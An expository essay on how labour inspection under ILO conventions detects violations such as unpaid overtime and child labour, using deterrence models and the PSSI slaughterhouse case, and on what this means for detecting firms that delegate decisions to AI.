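# Observability of compliance: labour inspection and the detection of AI delegation inside firms and agencies

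## What makes compliance with a rule observable

A country that limits how far its firms may delegate decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) may put those firms at a disadvantage. Competitors abroad can let software screen job applicants, set pay or dismiss staff without anyone reviewing individual cases, and where that is cheaper, they can undercut firms that still pay people to decide. Governments have had the same worry about working conditions. The founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour treaties, wrote in the preamble to its constitution that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs.

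Labour standards are a precedent for agreeing on limits to the use of AI in decisions. A shared minimum standard removes countries' fear of being undercut, but only if somebody can check compliance, and on that point the record of labour law is mixed. Menashe, in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced*, notes that critics often call the ILO's own enforcement ineffective, and argues that in practice the organisation relies on outside actors to enforce its norms. The ILO's procedures examine states, and checking firms is left to national inspectorates.

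Agreement on a text is at least possible. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual assembly, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that Articles 13 to 15 require states to make platforms disclose the automated systems that monitor workers, evaluate them or generate decisions about them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant adverse outcomes and, for matters such as suspension or termination, a review with appropriate human involvement. These rules limit the delegation of decisions to software, but only on digital labour platforms and only in states that ratify the convention. The government delegates of the United States and New Zealand voted against it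 and those of the United Kingdom and India abstained, according to the National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), so a country that ratifies may well compete with countries that do not.

Algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor, evaluate or sanction work, extends far beyond platforms. Wolters Kluwer cites a 2025 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 6,047 managers in six countries. About 90 per cent of the American managers, and on average 79 per cent of those in the European countries surveyed, worked in firms with at least one such tool. The survey figures do not show how many decisions these tools settle, which is what a limit on delegation would have to govern.

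### The basic terms

Labour inspection is the public service that checks workplaces against labour law and can order changes or start proceedings. For example, an inspector might visit a restaurant kitchen, compare the rota with the payroll, ask the dishwasher when she went home last night, and start proceedings over the missing overtime.

AI delegation means letting an AI system settle a decision in fact, whether or not a person formally approves it. For example, a delivery platform's software might close a courier's account after a run of poor ratings. (Human Rights Watch lists account suspension, along with pay and task allocation, among the things that many platforms control through automated systems.) The software has settled the decision if nobody at the company looks at the case, and also if an employee approves two hundred such closures in a morning without opening any of the files.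 A definition that excluded every decision a person formally approved would miss most of the problem, and existing law comes close to excluding them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Wolters Kluwer points out that some human participation may take a process outside that category even where the algorithm's recommendation weighed heavily.

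Observability of compliance is how reliably an outsider can tell whether somebody follows a rule. A diner can smell whether a restaurant keeps its smoking ban but can't tell whether the cook washed his hands, even though that rule is just as clear and the kitchen is only a few metres away. Observability is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking. A health inspector standing at the sink knows more than the diner does.

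### What an outsider needs in order to check

Checking compliance depends on a standard the checker can measure, a trace left by violations, a witness willing to speak, and a right of access. Few checks have all four in full, but strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another.

American wage law sets a very measurable standard. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), an employer must pay covered workers at least $7.25 an hour, and one and a half times their regular pay for hours beyond 40 in a week. An inspector can check this with a list of hours and a payslip. Some judgment is still needed, because the overtime rule exempts professional, executive and administrative employees, and the inspector may first have to decide whether a worker belongs to one of those groups. A standard of "appropriate human involvement" depends almost entirely on judgment. Two conscientious inspectors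 could watch the same supervisor spend forty seconds on a file and disagree about whether he was involved.

To be observable, a violation must also leave evidence, such as a time sheet, an unguarded machine or a child on the shop floor. People who break rules know this and choose methods that leave less of it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker noted that cash suits illegal dealings better than cheques because it leaves no record of the transaction. Currency held by American households and firms rose from 5 per cent of consumer spending in 1929 to 8 per cent in 1965, although the spread of credit should have lowered the ratio. Becker took the rise as indirect evidence that illegal activity had grown, though the inference is loose. With AI delegation, an offender may not even need to choose such a method, because a refusal decided by software can produce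 the same signed letter as one that a person considered for an hour.

When records are sparse or false, inspectors depend on witnesses. Workers usually know what hours they work, but they may not report a breach. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, notes that workers may not know that their pay breaks the law, may lack the time or money to complain, or may fear retaliation and the loss of their job. Migrant workers whose legal status depends on one employer have even more to lose. Australia changed its rules in 2024 so that a worker who has breached a visa condition in connection with exploitation at work can report the exploitation without losing the visa. When the breach involves AI delegation, the person affected by the decision, such as a rejected applicant or a suspended courier, commonly does not know how it was made. The people who do know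 work inside the organisation, and some of them took part in the delegation.

Finally, whoever checks compliance needs access. Two ILO conventions, No. 81 of 1947 and No. 129 of 1969 for agriculture, set out the powers of labour inspectors. Even where the law grants access, inspectors may go to the wrong firm, because inspectorates have trouble finding out which firm in a long subcontracting chain is the responsible employer. Similarly, when a firm rents its decision software from a supplier, it may be unclear where the evidence is held.

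Lawmakers can ask about all this before they pass a rule. In the ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards*, a background paper for a meeting of European employment ministers in July 2026, the organisation's staff proposed an "enforceability test" for new regulation. It has five checks:

- whether the rules are clear;
- whether anyone can verify compliance in practice;
- whether the authorities have the powers and resources they need;
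- whether digital tools support compliance or merely add reporting;
- whether sanctions are fair but strong enough to deter.

The ILO paper gives the test one short paragraph and no scoring method, so the test is only a list of questions to put to a draft law, though they are good questions. The answer to the second question is yes only if the four needs of checking are met. The paper also describes what follows if the answer is no. Where enforcement is weak, violations go unpunished and businesses that follow the law are at a disadvantage, which is the same undercutting problem, here between firms in one country.

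### When a violation pays

The last check, on sanctions, cannot stand apart from the second, because a sanction deters only in proportion to the chance that it falls. Becker gave this idea its standard form. A person commits an offence, in his account, if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Suppose an offence brings in g, the offender pays a penalty F if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. For somebody who weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, the offence is worth

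p × (g − F) + (1 − p) × g = g − p × F

and it stops paying once p × F reaches g. For a workplace rule it helps to split p in two. An inspector has to visit the firm, and the visit has to turn up the violation. Call the chance of a visit in a given period the inspection probability, q, and the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists the detection probability, d. A firm that weighs only money then complies if

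q × d × F ≥ g

A hypothetical firm would gain 10,000 a year by breaking a rule and would pay 100,000 if caught. Inspectors visit one firm in five each year (q = 0.2) and find four in five of the violations at the firms they visit (d = 0.8). The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 16,000, which is more than the gain, so the firm complies. If the violation is hard to see and a visit finds it only one time in ten (d = 0.1), the expected penalty drops to 2,000. For the expected penalty just to equal the gain, the legislator would have to raise the penalty to 500,000, or the inspectorate would have to visit every firm every year.

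Observability enters the condition through d, and a low d is hard to offset by inspecting more firms because the inspection probability cannot rise above 1. If d in the example falls to 0.05 with the same penalty, visiting every firm in the country once a year yields an expected penalty of 5,000, half of what is needed for deterrence. Hiring more inspectors then helps only if they visit each firm several times a year or get better at detecting violations.

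Raising the penalty looks easier, and there is an economic case for it. Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state loses least by pushing the chance of conviction towards zero and raising the punishment to match. Enforcement agencies have not behaved this way. Chang and Ehrlich (1985), in *On the Economics of Compliance with the Minimum Wage Law*, noted that American authorities were reluctant to impose high fines on employers, although these would have been far more efficient than spending heavily on detection.

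Economists first worked out this argument for employers in studies of the minimum wage, beginning with Ashenfelter and Smith's *Compliance with the minimum wage law* (1979). As Chang and Ehrlich restate that paper's model, a firm keeps its gain only if it escapes detection, and pays a fixed sanction if it does not. The condition is the same as long as F includes the gain the firm has to give back, which in the example means 10,000 returned plus a fine of 90,000. Chang and Ehrlich then tied the penalty to the underpayment and showed that it deters if it is more than 1/p times the amount withheld. The penalty must therefore exceed 6.25 times that amount when the combined chance of inspection and detection is 0.16, and fifty times when the chance is 0.02. An order only to repay the missing wages does not deter unless detection is certain.

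Actual penalties in the United States are often close to that bare order. Stansbury calculated that a firm expecting the typical penalty for a first violation of the FLSA would need to expect at least an 88 per cent chance of detection before compliance paid. If it also expected to owe damages on top of the back wages, the threshold would be 47 per cent, and for the most egregious first offenders it would be about one in three. The chance of a federal inspection in a given year may be as low as 2 per cent for some firms, even in sectors where violations are common. That annual figure somewhat understates the chance of detection, since a violation can run for several years and a complaint can bring an inspector who would not otherwise have come, but the gap is still very wide. Stansbury also describes a case in which observability would not help at all. An American employer who illegally dismisses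 a union organiser owes only reinstatement and back pay, so the dismissal can be profitable even if the firm is sure to be caught.

Many firms comply anyway, for reasons that the condition omits. Some want to protect their reputation, and Chang and Ehrlich mention the loss of public goodwill and government contracts. Others comply out of habit or because they think the rule is right. Becker put such influences into a catch-all variable and allowed that education might make people more law-abiding. Stansbury deliberately leaves reputation and ethics out of her calculation, arguing that a law that relies on them leaves workers at unscrupulous firms unprotected and puts scrupulous firms at a disadvantage. Her approach seems the right starting point for an agreement between competing countries, because the fear is of being undercut by firms that weigh only money.

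Wrongful findings are a more serious omission. In a later lecture Becker said that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent persons, and a small addition to the condition shows how much this matters. Let e be the chance that an inspection finds a violation at a firm that has in fact complied. Complying now carries an expected penalty too, q × e × F, and the firm weighs only the difference:

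q × (d − e) × F ≥ g

With d at 0.8 and e at 0.1, the first firm in the example still complies, because the difference comes to 14,000. With d at 0.1 and e at 0.05, the penalty of 500,000 meant to restore break-even produces a difference of only 5,000, and firms that comply still face an expected fine of 5,000 a year. If an inspector is as likely to accuse a firm that keeps the rule as one that breaks it, the left-hand side is zero, and no fine of any size gives a firm a reason to comply.

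## How a labour inspection works under the ILO conventions

An inspector's chance of uncovering a violation depends on who the inspector is and on what they may enter, read and ask. In most countries, these rules come from the ILO's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*. On 7 August 2026, Nepal became the 152nd state to ratify it, according to Diplomat Nepal's *Nepal Deposits Instruments of Ratification of the Labour Inspection Convention* (2026). Every member of the European Union has ratified it. An ILO list of 145 ratifying states from May 2016 included neither the United States nor China.

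The Convention requires a state to maintain inspectors who enforce its own labour law. It sets no minimum wage and no limit on working hours, so a country with a 35-hour week and one with a 60-hour week can both comply. Under Article 3, inspectors also advise employers and workers on how to follow the law, and they tell the government about abuses that no existing law covers. States may exempt mining and transport and, when they ratify, may exclude commercial workplaces.

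### The inspectors

Inspectors who can lose their jobs over a harsh report will tend to soften it. Article 6 therefore requires inspectors to be public officials with secure employment, independent of changes of government and of improper outside influence. Article 15 bars them from having any direct or indirect interest in the firms they supervise. The ILO's non-binding *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) warn that low salaries can lead inspectors to seek other income and create a risk of bribery.

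Some hazards, such as a harmful level of solvent vapour in the air, take specialist knowledge to recognise. Article 9 therefore requires states to involve qualified experts in inspections, "including specialists in medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry". The word "including" leaves the list open, so a state can add other fields.

Article 10 requires enough inspectors for the job, given how many workplaces there are, how large and scattered they are, and how complicated the law is, but it sets no fixed number. Article 11 requires local offices, transport and the repayment of travel expenses. The ILO notes that where the state does not repay travel costs, inspectors hardly ever reach some workplaces.

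### What they may do

The main powers stand in Article 12. Inspectors with proper credentials may enter any workplace liable to inspection at any hour of the day or night, without notice. If they merely have reasonable cause to believe that a building is such a workplace, they may enter it by day. Once inside, they may carry out any examination, test or enquiry they consider necessary, and in particular they may

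- question the employer or the staff, alone or in front of witnesses;
- demand and copy the books, registers and other documents that national law on conditions of work requires the firm to keep;
- make the firm put up the notices that the law requires;
- take samples of materials and substances for analysis, as long as they tell the employer.

The inspector's power over documents covers only those that the law requires the firm to keep. If no law requires a time register, a firm does nothing wrong by not having one, and the inspector has to rely on her general power to make enquiries. Much of what an inspection can find therefore depends on existing record-keeping rules.

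Article 13 lets inspectors order changes by a deadline if they reasonably believe that machinery, layout or working methods threaten health or safety, and order measures with immediate effect if the danger is imminent. In countries where inspectors cannot give these orders themselves, they must be able to apply to an authority that can. This power does not cover unpaid overtime. For violations in general, including unpaid overtime, Article 17 provides for prompt legal proceedings without prior warning, though inspectors may choose to warn or advise instead.

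Article 18 requires adequate penalties for violations and for obstructing an inspector. The penalty for obstruction should be set as carefully as the penalty for violations, because a firm that weighs only money will obstruct the inspector if the penalty for doing so is lower than the penalties for the violations the inspector would find.

Inspectors also need to learn of problems in workplaces they have not visited. Under Article 14 they must be notified of industrial accidents and occupational diseases, in the cases that national law lays down. Workers' complaints are the other main source. To protect the people who make them, Article 15 requires inspectors to keep the source of a complaint absolutely confidential and not to let the employer know that a complaint prompted the visit. This works only if the inspectorate also makes many visits that no complaint prompted. Otherwise an employer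 could infer from any visit that someone had complained, and could probably identify the complainant in a small workshop.

The same article gives firms some protection. Inspectors must not reveal manufacturing or commercial secrets, even after they leave the service, and face penalties if they do. This weakens an employer's case for keeping an inspector away from a process because it is secret.

Article 16 requires states to inspect workplaces as often and as thoroughly as necessary, without naming an interval. The public can partly check whether they do, because Articles 20 and 21 require the inspectorate to publish an annual report. It must include the number of workplaces liable to inspection, the number of workers in them, and statistics of visits, violations, penalties, accidents and diseases. Dividing the number of workplaces visited by the number liable to inspection gives a rough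 probability of inspection. Using the number of visits instead can make this estimate too high, since inspectors may visit the same workplace several times, so a non-binding Recommendation of 1947 asks states to count the workplaces they visited more than once. The probability of detecting a violation can't be calculated from these reports, because they don't include violations that inspectors failed to find.

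### Farms and public offices

Convention No. 81 applies to industry and commerce. Convention No. 129 of 1969 extends inspection to agriculture, and 56 states had ratified it by January 2023. According to the ILO paper for employment ministers, six members of the European Union have not ratified it: Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Ireland and Lithuania.

Agricultural inspectors have nearly the same powers, with adjustments for workplaces where people also live. They may not enter the farmer's home without his consent or a special authorisation, but they may interview anybody on the farm, not just the employer and his staff. Unless it would harm their work, they must announce themselves to the workers or their representatives as well as to the employer. They must also tell the workers' representatives at once about any defects they find and any orders they give. Convention No. 81 requires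 only that inspectors notify the employer of their presence. Agricultural inspectors also take part in preventive checks on new machinery and substances that look dangerous.

A Protocol of 1995, in force since 1998, covers the remaining workplaces, such as ministry offices, under the term "non-commercial services sector". A state that ratifies it may exclude central government administration, the armed services, the police and prisons, wholly or partly, if inspecting them would raise substantial special problems. Alternatively, the state may include them but restrict inspections, for instance by requiring inspectors to have a security clearance, to come by appointment, or to do without certain confidential documents. Access is thus weakest in the state's own offices, where an appointment gives a ministry time to prepare what the inspector will see.

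### A visit from start to finish

An inspector might choose to visit a furniture workshop because a worker complained about unpaid overtime, because somebody there lost a finger, or because furniture makers are in the inspectorate's plan for the year. The ILO advises inspectorates not to rely on complaints alone, since the most vulnerable workers often make none. It also sees value in announcing which industries inspectors will target, because some firms will then fix problems before anyone visits. The visits remain largely a surprise as long as firms don't know the date.

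The inspector reads the file before she leaves the office. The ILO's guidelines list fourteen kinds of background information to collect, including the number of young workers, the equipment and chemicals in use, recent accidents, earlier violations and whether several employers share the site. She can then compare the file with what she finds. If the social security records show twenty-five employees and she counts forty people working, the employer has to account for the other fifteen.

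The inspector arrives unannounced at half past seven in the evening. She is following up a complaint about late shifts, which she will not mention to the employer. She looks around first, because the scene can change within minutes. Fourteen people are still at work, one circular saw has no guard, and a boy who looks about fourteen is sweeping next to it. The varnishing room smells strongly of solvent, so she takes a sample of the varnish and tells the employer she has taken it.

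Next she talks to the workers one at a time, away from the foreman. She asks each when they started, when they went home yesterday and how the firm pays them. She also interviews people who seem to have no grievance, with the same questions, so that nobody stands out as the one who complained. She asks for the time register, the payroll and the boy's papers only after these interviews.

Each of these sources has a weakness that another can make up for. The inspector's own observations are hard to dispute, but they cover a single evening. The register covers the whole year, but the employer wrote it. The workers remember the year, but they may be frightened, coached or hoping for back pay. In this workshop, the register shows everyone leaving at five, but the inspector saw fourteen people at their machines at half past seven. The entry for that day is therefore false, and the other entries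 can hardly be trusted. Five workers, interviewed separately, describe late shifts every Tuesday and Thursday. Delivery notes, which the employer hands over without much thought, show vans loading at nine in the evening on the same days.

To hide the overtime, the employer would have had to falsify the register, make the payroll and delivery notes agree with it, coach forty people, and send the late shift home before a visit he did not know about. Some employers may manage even that, but each additional source makes a consistent lie harder to construct, and an unannounced visit leaves little time to do it.

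The inspector's next step depends on the violation. She orders the employer to stop using the saw at once, which the ILO calls a prohibition notice. In the ILO's view, an appeal should not generally suspend such a notice, because the danger would continue while a court considered the matter. If the laboratory finds that the varnish needs better ventilation than the room has, she issues an improvement notice with a deadline. Under the guidelines, inspectors should distinguish serious, repeated or deliberate violations, which call for a penalty, from minor ones and misunderstandings, for which a warning may be enough. Forty false finishing times can't be a misunderstanding, so she starts proceedings over the false register, and also over the missing overtime pay. If the boy proves to be under the legal age for the job, she starts proceedings over that too.

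An employer can receive both an order to remove the danger and a penalty for having created it. The inspector then writes her report, which the ILO suggests finishing within one week of a routine visit. The report goes into the workshop's file for the next inspector to read. On a follow-up visit, an inspector checks whether the guard is still on the saw.

The ILO accepts that inspectors can do some of this remotely, for example when they only need to check documents, take testimony or confirm a repair from a photograph. A remote inspection of this workshop would have provided much less evidence. The inspector would have seen a tidy register and spoken to workers on a screen, without knowing whether the foreman was standing behind the screen.

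### Inspectors and visits in numbers

How often inspectors use these powers varies widely. The table uses ILO statistics from *Labour inspection visits per inspector* and *Inspectors per 10'000 employed persons*, republished on the website DBnomics. The staffing figures are the lowest and highest in each country's series, so they come from different years. The last column multiplies them by the 2022 visit rate, so it is only a rough indication.

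| Country | Inspectors per 10,000 employed people | Visits per inspector, 2022 | Implied visits per 10,000 employed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.18–0.41 | 359 | 65–147 |
| Austria | 0.70–0.80 | 156 | 109–125 |
| Belgium | 0.58–0.67 | 104 | 61–70 |
| Bulgaria | 0.93–1.13 | 120 | 112–136 |

Argentina's inspectors made 132,157 visits in 2022, according to DBnomics' *Number of labour inspection visits to workplaces during the year*. At an average of 359 visits each, that implies about 368 inspectors nationwide. Belgium has had more inspectors per worker than Argentina in every year of the series, but on these figures it may well have made fewer visits per worker. Inspectors in poorer countries can make far fewer visits each. The 2022 average was about eight in Burkina Faso and 62 in Burundi.

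The ILO rejects inspectors per worker as a sole benchmark, and the comparison between Argentina and Belgium shows one reason. The ILO argues that the ratio omits most of what Article 10 tells states to consider, such as the number, size and location of workplaces, the complexity of the law and the money available. For example, two countries with the same law could each have ten inspectors for 100,000 workers. If the first country's workers are in fifty large factories, each inspector has five sites. If the second country's workers are in 20,000 small shops, each inspector has 2,000, and a shopkeeper there could easily go a whole career without meeting one.

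Counting visits is an improvement, but visits differ too. The Argentine figures come from a national plan for the registration of employment, and checking whether a firm has registered its staff presumably takes less time than examining its machines. An inspectorate can also raise its visit rate by choosing easy firms and leaving quickly. The ILO paper for employment ministers therefore puts more weight on whether enforcement changes behaviour, including at firms that inspectors have not visited. It acknowledges that this is hard to measure, because compliance can improve for reasons unrelated to inspection.

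### How the ILO checks states

The ILO itself sends no inspectors into workplaces, and nobody from its headquarters in Geneva has the right to walk into the furniture workshop.

A state that ratifies an ILO convention must report regularly on what it has done to implement it (DevelopmentAid, *ILO releases 2025 report of the Committee of Experts*). States that ratify Convention No. 193 on platform work will have the same duty. The Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations, a body of independent jurists, examines the reports and publishes comments. A committee of government, employer and worker delegates then discusses some of the cases in public at the annual Conference.

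The ILO's *Rules of the game* (2019), an introduction to its standards, lists two further procedures that start with an accusation, called representations and complaints. An organisation of employers or workers can make a representation that a state is failing to observe a convention it has ratified. A complaint can come from another state that has ratified the same convention, from a delegate to the Conference or from the ILO's Governing Body, and it can lead to a commission of inquiry.

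All this works best on restrictions written into law, because lawyers in Geneva can read a statute without visiting the country. A government might, for example, require inspectors to give employers notice or to obtain another agency's consent before a visit. The ILO guidelines, which rest partly on six surveys by the Committee of Experts, call for both requirements to be removed as incompatible with Conventions No. 81 and No. 129. With a day's notice, the employer in the workshop example would have fitted the guard, told the boy to stay at home and sent everyone off at five, and the false register would have matched what the inspector saw.

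It is harder for the ILO in Geneva to tell whether inspectors use the powers that the law leaves intact, though annual statistics sometimes show this. Azerbaijan ratified Convention No. 129 in 2000, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning labour inspection in agriculture*, a Dutch government list of the parties, and has also ratified No. 81. In 2015 its inspectors made an average of 1.9 visits each, compared with 44.1 in the year with the highest average that DBnomics records. The figures do not show the cause, but it is hard to see how fewer than two visits per inspector in a year could amount to inspecting workplaces as often as necessary.

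However, governments compile these statistics themselves. A government that wanted to look diligent could count a telephone call as a visit, and the Committee of Experts could not send anyone to check the inspectors' diaries. The Committee can learn of such miscounting from trade unions and employers' organisations, which may submit their own observations on a government's report. This is one form of the reliance on outside actors that Menashe describes, and it helps the ILO least in countries where independent unions are weak or banned.

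## How well inspectors detect excessive hours, child labour and workplace hazards

Annual reports can't show how many violations inspectors miss, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as surveys that question workers or children directly, or accidents at workplaces that had just passed an inspection. This evidence is patchy, but it shows that the chance of detection varies greatly with the type of violation and, for the same violation, with the time of day inspectors visit.

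### Working hours

Standards for working hours, like those for wages, are measurable. European Union law caps the average working week at 48 hours, including overtime, and gives workers eleven hours of rest in every 24. An inspector can still see a saw without a guard the next day, but overtime leaves no evidence unless someone recorded it.

Since inspectors can demand only the records that the law requires, a lot depends on what employers must write down. A Spanish trade union, the CCOO, took this question to court against the Spanish arm of Deutsche Bank. It wanted the bank to record the time that each employee worked each day. The bank answered that Spanish law, as the country's Supreme Court had interpreted it, generally required a record of overtime only. Such a record has an obvious flaw. If the page for March is blank, either nobody worked overtime in March or nobody recorded it, and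 an inspector can't tell which without knowing the ordinary hours as well. The Spanish court hearing the case reported that 53.7 per cent of overtime hours in Spain went unrecorded. (The figure presumably comes from asking workers, because no register could supply it.)

That court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where it became C-55/18. The Court ruled that every member state must require employers to set up an objective, reliable and accessible system for measuring how long each worker works each day (*Member States must require employers to set up a system*, 2019). It reasoned that without such a system nobody can establish how many hours a person worked or when, and workers find it excessively difficult to enforce their rights. It rejected the Spanish and British governments' objections about the cost to employers. States may choose the form of the system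 and adapt it to the sector and the size of the firm, so a paper sheet may well be enough for a small bakery.

Under such a duty, a missing register is itself a violation, which an inspector can establish in a few minutes by asking to see the register. Legislators can use the same approach elsewhere. When compliance with a rule is hard to observe, they can add a record-keeping rule that is easy to check. This approach does not address employers who keep a register but falsify it.

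Greece has tried to make working hours harder to falsify with a digital work card. Employees clock in and out electronically, and the times go to a government system called ERGANI. An employer can't secretly rewrite the register before an inspection, because the state already has a copy. To hide overtime, the employer has to get staff to clock out and keep working. An inspector who visits during those extra hours can detect this by comparing the people at work with the list of those who have clocked out. The card covers more than two million workers, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, which also reports fines of more than 1.2 million euros in a single month for incorrect use.

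The Greek news site Reader.gr reports that the country's inspectors carried out 79,207 inspections and imposed 18,264 sanctions in 2024, compared with 82,412 inspections and 17,556 sanctions in 2025. Fines rose over the same period from 49.6 million to 53.5 million euros, or roughly 3,000 euros per sanction in 2025. According to Newsbeast, the violation rate in the inspectorate's checks was 29.1 per cent in 2023, rose slightly in 2024 and fell below 27 per cent in 2025. Inspectors do not choose firms at random, so these rates do not show that about a quarter of Greek employers break labour law or that the number is falling.

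Suppose a country has 100,000 firms. Of the 20,000 in risky trades such as catering, 40 per cent break the rules, and of the other 80,000, 10 per cent do. That makes 16,000 offenders, or 16 per cent of all firms. An inspectorate that spends 80 per cent of its visits on the risky trades and finds every violation there is will report a share of

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 per cent

which is more than twice the true figure. If the inspectorate gets better at choosing targets and spends 90 per cent of its visits on the risky trades, the reported share rises to 37 per cent, although no firm has changed its behaviour. Missed violations push the figure the other way. If inspectors find only half of what is there, the 34 per cent becomes 17, which is close to the truth, but only by accident.

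The Greek inspectorate uses risk models based on work card data and directs its visits to trades such as tourism, catering, couriers and construction. Its violation share is therefore probably higher than the share among all firms, unless inspectors miss many violations. The fall in that share since 2023 might reflect better compliance, a different choice of firms, or employers who have adapted to the card. To find out, the inspectorate would have to inspect some firms chosen at random and publish those results separately. Newsbeast mentions high violation shares in private healthcare, telecommunications and hairdressing, where the card does not yet apply fully. This is consistent with the idea that the card helps, but these trades differ in many other ways from those the card fully covers, such as supermarkets.

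An employer can keep two sets of books if no outside body holds a copy of the records. This is a familiar practice in factories that make clothes or electronics for foreign brands. The brands' auditors get time sheets and payrolls that show eight-hour days and every Sunday free. The factory pays its workers from another set, because a manager can't remember the overtime of two thousand people on piece rates. A true record therefore usually exists somewhere, perhaps on the accountant's own laptop.

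An auditor who can't find the true books has to look for papers that nobody thought to forge, like the delivery notes in the furniture workshop. Clothing factories often log broken needles to keep fragments out of the clothes, and an entry dated Sunday shows that somebody was sewing that day. Time records that are too neat are another warning sign, since forty people never all arrive at exactly eight o'clock. A careful forger will think of both, and the auditor then has to rely on the workers to reveal that the books are false.

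Even an honest record contains mistakes. If an employee forgets to clock out, the register shows that she worked all night, and an inspector who relied on it alone could wrongly accuse the employer. Office entry records also miss work done at home. If a bank clerk answers e-mails in bed at eleven at night, she and her employer may sincerely disagree about whether she was working.

### Children in the night shift

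To detect child labour, an inspector has to establish a person's age, and the legal age limit depends on the work. The statistical definition in ILO and UNICEF's *Child Labour* (2025) counts any employment below the age of 12 as child labour. From 12 to 14, it excludes light work of less than 14 hours a week. From 15 to 17, it counts only hazardous work or a working week of 43 hours or more. National laws set somewhat different limits, but most have similar age tiers.

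Inspectors can recognise a nine-year-old as a child on sight, but they can't reliably tell whether a boy working next to a meat saw is 17 or 18, so they depend on documents. The ILO's Minimum Age Convention of 1973 (No. 138) requires states to make employers keep registers with the names and ages, or dates of birth, of everybody under 18 who works for them, with official proof where possible. A dishonest employer can leave a child out of the register or enter her under the name of an adult cousin. Where many births are never registered, there may be no genuine document to check the register against. The inspector can ask the child which class she is in at school or ask a doctor to estimate her age, but the doctor's estimate can easily be off by a year or two.

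Children can go unnoticed for a long time even in large, registered workplaces, as they did at Packers Sanitation Services, an American company that cleaned slaughterhouses under contract to some of the country's largest meat producers. It employed at least 102 children aged 13 to 17 at 13 plants in eight states, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *More than 100 children illegally employed in hazardous jobs, federal investigation finds* (2023). They worked overnight with caustic chemicals, cleaning equipment such as brisket saws and head splitters, and at least three were injured.

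Twenty-seven of the children worked at a JBS meat plant in Grand Island, Nebraska. The American broadcaster Scripps News counted 22 inspections of the plant over ten years in the Department's data. Inspectors recorded 16 violations, from unsafe wiring to improper machine guards, but issued no citation for child labour. According to a court document and Scripps News, PSSI had employed minors in Grand Island since at least 2019, so some of the inspections probably came too early to find them. The kinds of violation also suggest that many of the visitors were safety inspectors, who work for a different agency from the officials who enforce child labour law. But a JBS employee told the broadcaster that the young workers would have been obvious to anyone who looked in the middle of the night. An inspector who came by day would not have seen the cleaners at work.

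Officials responsible for child labour had no more success. In its defence, PSSI pointed out that the Wage and Hour Division, the branch of the Labor Department that enforces the rules on pay and child labour, had audited it a dozen times without finding a child labour violation. If children were working at the audited plants at the time, those results are evidence that audits miss child labour.

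PSSI also said that its procedures had caught more than 8,000 problems with employees' identity documents since 2020, and it complained of widespread identity fraud. False papers may well explain how some children were hired, but not all of them, because the Labor Department found that the company's own systems had flagged some young workers as minors and that the company had ignored the flags. According to Fortune (2022), some of the teenagers told investigators that "everyone there knew". So there were many witnesses, but they worked for the company or earned money from it.

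SupplyChainBrain, a trade news site, reports that a middle school in Grand Island told the police about a 14-year-old who had come to class with acid burns on her hands and knees. She told school staff that she worked nights at a slaughterhouse. CBS News also reports that the school's concerns led to the investigation. The girl's burns could be seen outside the plant, and PSSI could not coach or dismiss her teachers.

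Investigators found the child labour quickly once they knew what to look for. The Wage and Hour Division began its work in August 2022. On 9 November the Department went to court with evidence of at least 31 children working at three plants, and the next day a judge issued a temporary order against the company. Investigators arrived with search warrants, and the Department says the adults who had recruited and supervised the children tried to obstruct the investigators. By February 2023 they had found 102 children.

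The Department called this a corporate-wide failure. PSSI disagreed, saying that it had hired nearly 70,000 people at about 400 plants during the period under investigation and that 73 per cent of the alleged violations occurred at three plants. By PSSI's hiring figure, the 102 children whom investigators could confirm made up about 0.15 per cent of the people hired. If they had been spread evenly across all the plants, an inspector who drew fifty personnel files at random would have had about a 7 per cent chance of picking a child's file, and that file might have carried an adult's name. Because so many of the children worked at a few plants, a single night visit to one of them would have been a far better check than any sample of paperwork.

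PSSI paid the legal maximum of $15,138 for each child, or about $1.5 million in total. JBS then ended its contract with the company. Losing such a large customer may well have hurt PSSI more than the penalty, but the risk of losing it had not stopped the company from employing children.

### Where the other children work

A slaughterhouse is an unusual place for child labour. The ILO and UNICEF estimate that 137.6 million children aged 5 to 17, or 7.8 per cent of that age group, were in child labour in 2024. The table gives their estimates by sector; the first column is the sum of their figures for hazardous and other child labour.

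| Sector | Children in child labour (millions) | Share of all child labour | In hazardous work (millions) | Hazardous share within the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 83.4 | 61% | 25.4 | 30% |
| Services | 36.7 | 27% | 17.5 | 48% |
| Industry | 17.5 | 13% | 11.1 | 64% |

Factories, mines and building sites, the workplaces most people would think of inspecting, account for about one in eight children in child labour. Most of the work in agriculture takes place on smallholdings and subsistence farms, where the employer is usually a parent. These farms have neither a payroll nor a register to compare it with. The children are also younger than those in Nebraska. Seventy-nine million of the 137.6 million are between 5 and 11, so an inspector who saw them would rarely doubt their age.

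Inspectors contribute almost nothing to the 2024 global estimates of child labour. ILO and UNICEF's *Methodology of the 2024 ILO-UNICEF Global Estimates of Child Labour* (2025) explains that the data come from national surveys, mostly of households, in 107 countries with about 60 per cent of the world's children. A statistical model is used to estimate the rest. The quality of the result therefore depends on what people tell interviewers, who usually ask an adult whether a child works.

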